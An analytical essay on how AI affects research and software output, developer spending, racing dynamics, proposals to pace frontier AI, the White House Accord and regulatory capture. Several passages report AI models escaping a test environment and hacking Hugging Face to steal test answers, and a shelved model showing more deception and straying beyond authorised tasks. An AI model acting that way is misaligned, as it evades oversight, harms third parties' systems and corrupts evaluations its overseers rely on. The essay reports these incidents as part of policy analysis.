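OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a faster way to find the cheapest set of links that connects a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that an AI model had generated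 the main ideas and that they had verified, simplified and clarified these.

This is almost purely productive capability, because anyone can use a theorem without leaving less of it for others. Places at the field's leading conferences are limited. STOC, one of the most important, drew about 800 submissions in each of its two previous editions, and in November 2026 it had 1,665 on its public list for 2027. If it accepted 200 papers either way, an average paper's chance of acceptance would fall from 25% to 12%.

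*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) reports that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The organisers limited each author to five submissions, made the submissions public under the authors' names, and asked for a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions doubled despite these rules. Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) that a group of theory faculty urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards. If every committee did so, a fourth paper would no longer improve anyone's chances of a job.

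The extra 865 submissions aren't pure involution, since some of them presumably contain good results that people can read whether or not STOC accepts them. But a result now earns its author less distinction, even though it is just as useful, because many other people can produce something comparable. Aaronson thought that an AI-assisted paper by Yupan Liu on quantum proofs would have been a top result of 2025, yet he had almost forgotten it days after it appeared.

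### More code and a few more releases

In software, the gap between effort and results is easier to measure but harder to explain. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's account of their study, *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 divided by 1.3).

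The difference has more ordinary explanations than waste. Someone has to decide what to build, then review and test the code. If reviewers can handle only 30% more, the rest of the code waits in a queue. Releases may also have become larger, with more features and fixes in each. Programmers may be writing tools for their colleagues, which a count of public releases leaves out, or trying ideas they used to consider too much work to test. The measure itself may also have changed meaning, because a programmer with an AI assistant may save work more often or accept longer code for the same task.

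*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed code changes, doubled per developer, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This suggests that the additional code wasn't simply bad. But the order also gave developers a reason to split one change into two.

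The download figure fits a contest somewhat better. People have limited time to try new software. If 30% more releases shared the same number of downloads, each would get 23% fewer on average, and every developer might need to release more often just to keep its share. Even then, a user who still downloads one program may get a better one. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what people accomplish with the software, or what they would pay for it.

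### What the developers spend, earn and charge

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which are among the companies behind these tools, expected to invest about $650 billion in 2026, roughly 60% more than in 2025, according to a Bloomberg count from February 2026. Much of this money goes to data centres and the chips inside them.

OpenAI's revenue has so far grown about as fast as its computing capacity. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, published these figures in January 2026:

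| Year | Computing capacity (gigawatts) | Annualised revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | More than 20 |

OpenAI's annual revenue therefore stayed at about $10 billion per gigawatt over these three years. The cotton farmers of the Yangzi delta, by contrast, earned less for each added day of work. But revenue isn't profit, and investors have paid for much of OpenAI's expansion.

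They have done so because they expect a very large prize. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $14 billion in February 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. By September, its leaked prospectus for a share sale described how it could reach a valuation above $2 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Contest theory predicts that rivals will spend more as the prize grows, though a high valuation can reflect new markets as well as a hope of beating competitors.

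The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen sharply. In March 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. Chinese developers made especially large cuts. In May 2024, DeepSeek began charging 1 yuan per million tokens, or word fragments, of input to a new model. Later that month, Alibaba cut one model's price for the same amount from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan, and Baidu made two models free. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half in September 2025.

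Some of these cuts reflect models that cost less to run, which benefits everyone. Others may take prices below cost, as in the solar industry, in which case the developers' investors are paying part of the customers' bills. Price lists don't show which kind of cut a developer has made.

### Position or output?

A developer's accounts don't show whether a new model has enlarged the market or taken customers from rivals. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on a model and earns $8 billion from it. If all $8 billion comes from people who had no use for AI before, the industry's sales rise by the full amount. If $6 billion comes from customers who left a rival, the industry's sales rise by only $2 billion, less than the model cost. Industry sales are also an incomplete measure of what the model has added, since customers may have switched because it is much better, and they may be getting far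 more from it than they pay.

The overall market is growing. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from more than 800 million a year earlier, and Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million. Many people use both, but the two companies can't simply have been taking users from each other. This makes it hard to call the whole industry involuted.

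The computing power that AI developers use to compete with each other probably goes mostly to research, since computing power that serves customers benefits them directly. When several companies each train a similar model, customers could perhaps have managed with fewer models, although they would then have had less choice and higher prices. Public figures do not seem to allow a reliable estimate of how much spending goes to competition, because companies disclose little about how they divide their computing power, and a training run that puts a developer ahead of its rivals also lets its customers do new things.

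AI research is speeding up in at least one company. The evaluator METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. So the company treats this knowledge, whatever its other uses, as something rivals could use against it.

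OpenAI's figures suggest the same, but results vary by task. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, though the company's own cost is presumably lower. Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in October, although its chief said in November that AI's help in building new models had been a major factor in recent gains.

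A speed-up can give a developer a lead if no other developer has it, but not if all of them do, at least in Gan's model, where only the gaps between arrival dates affect who wins. If all of them sped up, customers would get better products sooner, but safety researchers would have less time.

Faster progress can also intensify the race. If the reward for a head start stays the same, laboratories in the model put 33% of their computing power into capability research when a full-speed takeoff would last 36 months, 50% when it would last 18 months, and 95%, the most the model allows, when it would last 12. Each month at a dangerous level carries more risk in a shorter takeoff, so moving through that level quickly avoids more exposure, while waiting reduces the overall danger by less.

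### Calls to slow down

More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, published on July 28, 2026, and the total later passed 1,300. The signers included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down. They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they didn't want a pause.

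The letter came after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less careful rivals. They thought the companies needed neutral checks and common rules. Their argument resembles the pacing models, in which a firm slows down only if it can count on its rival to do the same.

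Amodei (2026) went further two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities". His reasons were that AI had been speeding up AI research since roughly the summer and that the Hugging Face incident could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the danger, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce that danger.

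His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

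Anthropic committed only to the first step. In October it gave six METR staff access of this kind, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Outsiders with such access could check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but the access doesn't slow the company down. METR's estimate of doubled speed at Anthropic is for October, the month after Amodei published his essay. It shows how little a company may change its own pace while it waits for other companies to agree to slow down. It doesn't show that Amodei was insincere, since his plan makes slower progress depend on that agreement.

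OpenAI made a more visible sacrifice when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for a new flagship.

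The episode shows that a developer in a close race will sometimes hold back a product. But OpenAI held back only a release and continued to develop new models. A model that deceives its users would also have been bad for business, so holding it back may not have gone against the company's interest. On September 29, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, which makes the company's record look less consistent. Basu notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, also said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

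### The argument about China

The US Treasury Secretary has opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would not pause. This is a serious objection to a unilateral slowdown. The best Chinese models are some months behind the American ones. If the gap is six months, and American developers halve their speed while Chinese developers continue at the old American pace, the lead is gone after a year. In that year the Americans make six months' worth of progress, so they gain six extra months for safety work.

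A leader that slows down alone can gain only about as much time as its lead before its rival catches up. The year or two that Amodei wants would therefore require a longer lead, slower Chinese progress or Chinese participation. He believes coordinated pacing needn't sacrifice America's lead. That could be right if Chinese developers learn much of what they know from American models, because an American slowdown would then slow them too.

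The objection is weaker against what the July letter's signatories requested, because they wanted the tools to be international. Some experts told Nolan that the way forward would be a deal with verification and limits on both sides, like nuclear arms control. It is uncertain whether China would accept one, but its refusal to pause while the United States races is little evidence of what it would do if each could check on the other.

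### What the White House Accord requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from September 29, 2026. President Trump signed it together with the heads of OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. "Super intelligence" here is simply Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. The accord is one page long and commits each company to four layers of control:

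1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also promise to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan quotes their statement that they are "committed to doing this" and a remark that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The accord has no penalties or limit on speed and does not require the companies to publish their audits. Nothing in it is legally binding, so Trump's description of it as "morally binding" seems accurate.

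Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the accord aimed to give Americans confidence that the technology works as intended. He called it a start that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Amodei also called it only a start, while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. An outside auditor offers limited protection if the company decides what the auditor may examine.

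Gan makes a different objection, which would apply even if every audit were excellent. A laboratory that speeds up still improves its chance of winning the prize and still bears only part of the danger it adds. The accord changes neither fact, so in his model the laboratories race as fast as before. Audits could still help by making laboratories do more safety research, but the race offsets some of the benefit:

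| Safety research (share of computing power) | Capability research in a race | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

In the last row, the laboratories devote everything they don't use for safety research to capability research. Giving safety research five times as much computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, while a shared rule on speed lowers it by 69 points without any additional safety research.

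A voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't hold in the model either, since each laboratory would gain by breaking it. Making the four layers compulsory would still leave laboratories free to choose their speed. But a binding rule needn't be as drastic as the one in the table. If the laboratories could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. A 12-month delay is within the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

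The model may be too pessimistic about audits. It leaves out the possibility that an auditor finds a dangerous flaw and persuades the board to stop, and OpenAI has stopped a release because of its own tests. It also fixes each laboratory's research share for the whole race, whereas in the models of restraint, firms may hold back if they can see their rivals doing so. Audits could show them this if rivals learned the results, but under the accord the results go to a committee of the company's own board.

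### Who gains from an agreement?

Critics have long accused AI companies of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit themselves. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn this charge. The charge deserves attention because an agreement among today's leading companies could protect them from newcomers.

Safety standards can favor large companies, most simply through fixed costs. If audits and internal teams cost $20 million a year, they take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Regular meetings among competitors are another danger, since people who meet to discuss safety standards can also discuss prices or customers. Gan cites a law firm's warning that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

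A limit on speed would go further and tend to preserve the current ranking of developers. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", presumably to reassure companies that fear losing ground. A smaller rival hoping to catch up might object that this protects the leaders' advantage.

The accord does little to protect incumbents at present, because it is voluntary and covers only its six signatories, so a new company can ignore it. The charge that it protects them would become stronger if Congress turned the four layers into law for every developer. Applying the law only above some large amount of computing power would weaken the charge, because the costs would fall on the companies that can best afford them. A limit on speed at the frontier would also restrict the leaders first, as long as the companies behind them were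 free to continue until they reached the frontier.

Protection for incumbents could even make the race safer. In the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, fewer developers means less danger, so a rule that kept newcomers out might reduce the risk while raising prices. Customers would then pay for the added safety, and the companies would collect the money. A common limit on research speed that left firms free to compete on price would avoid some of this cost. Gan thinks the law should distinguish such limits from agreements on prices or output, but his model doesn't include prices, so it can't show that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless.
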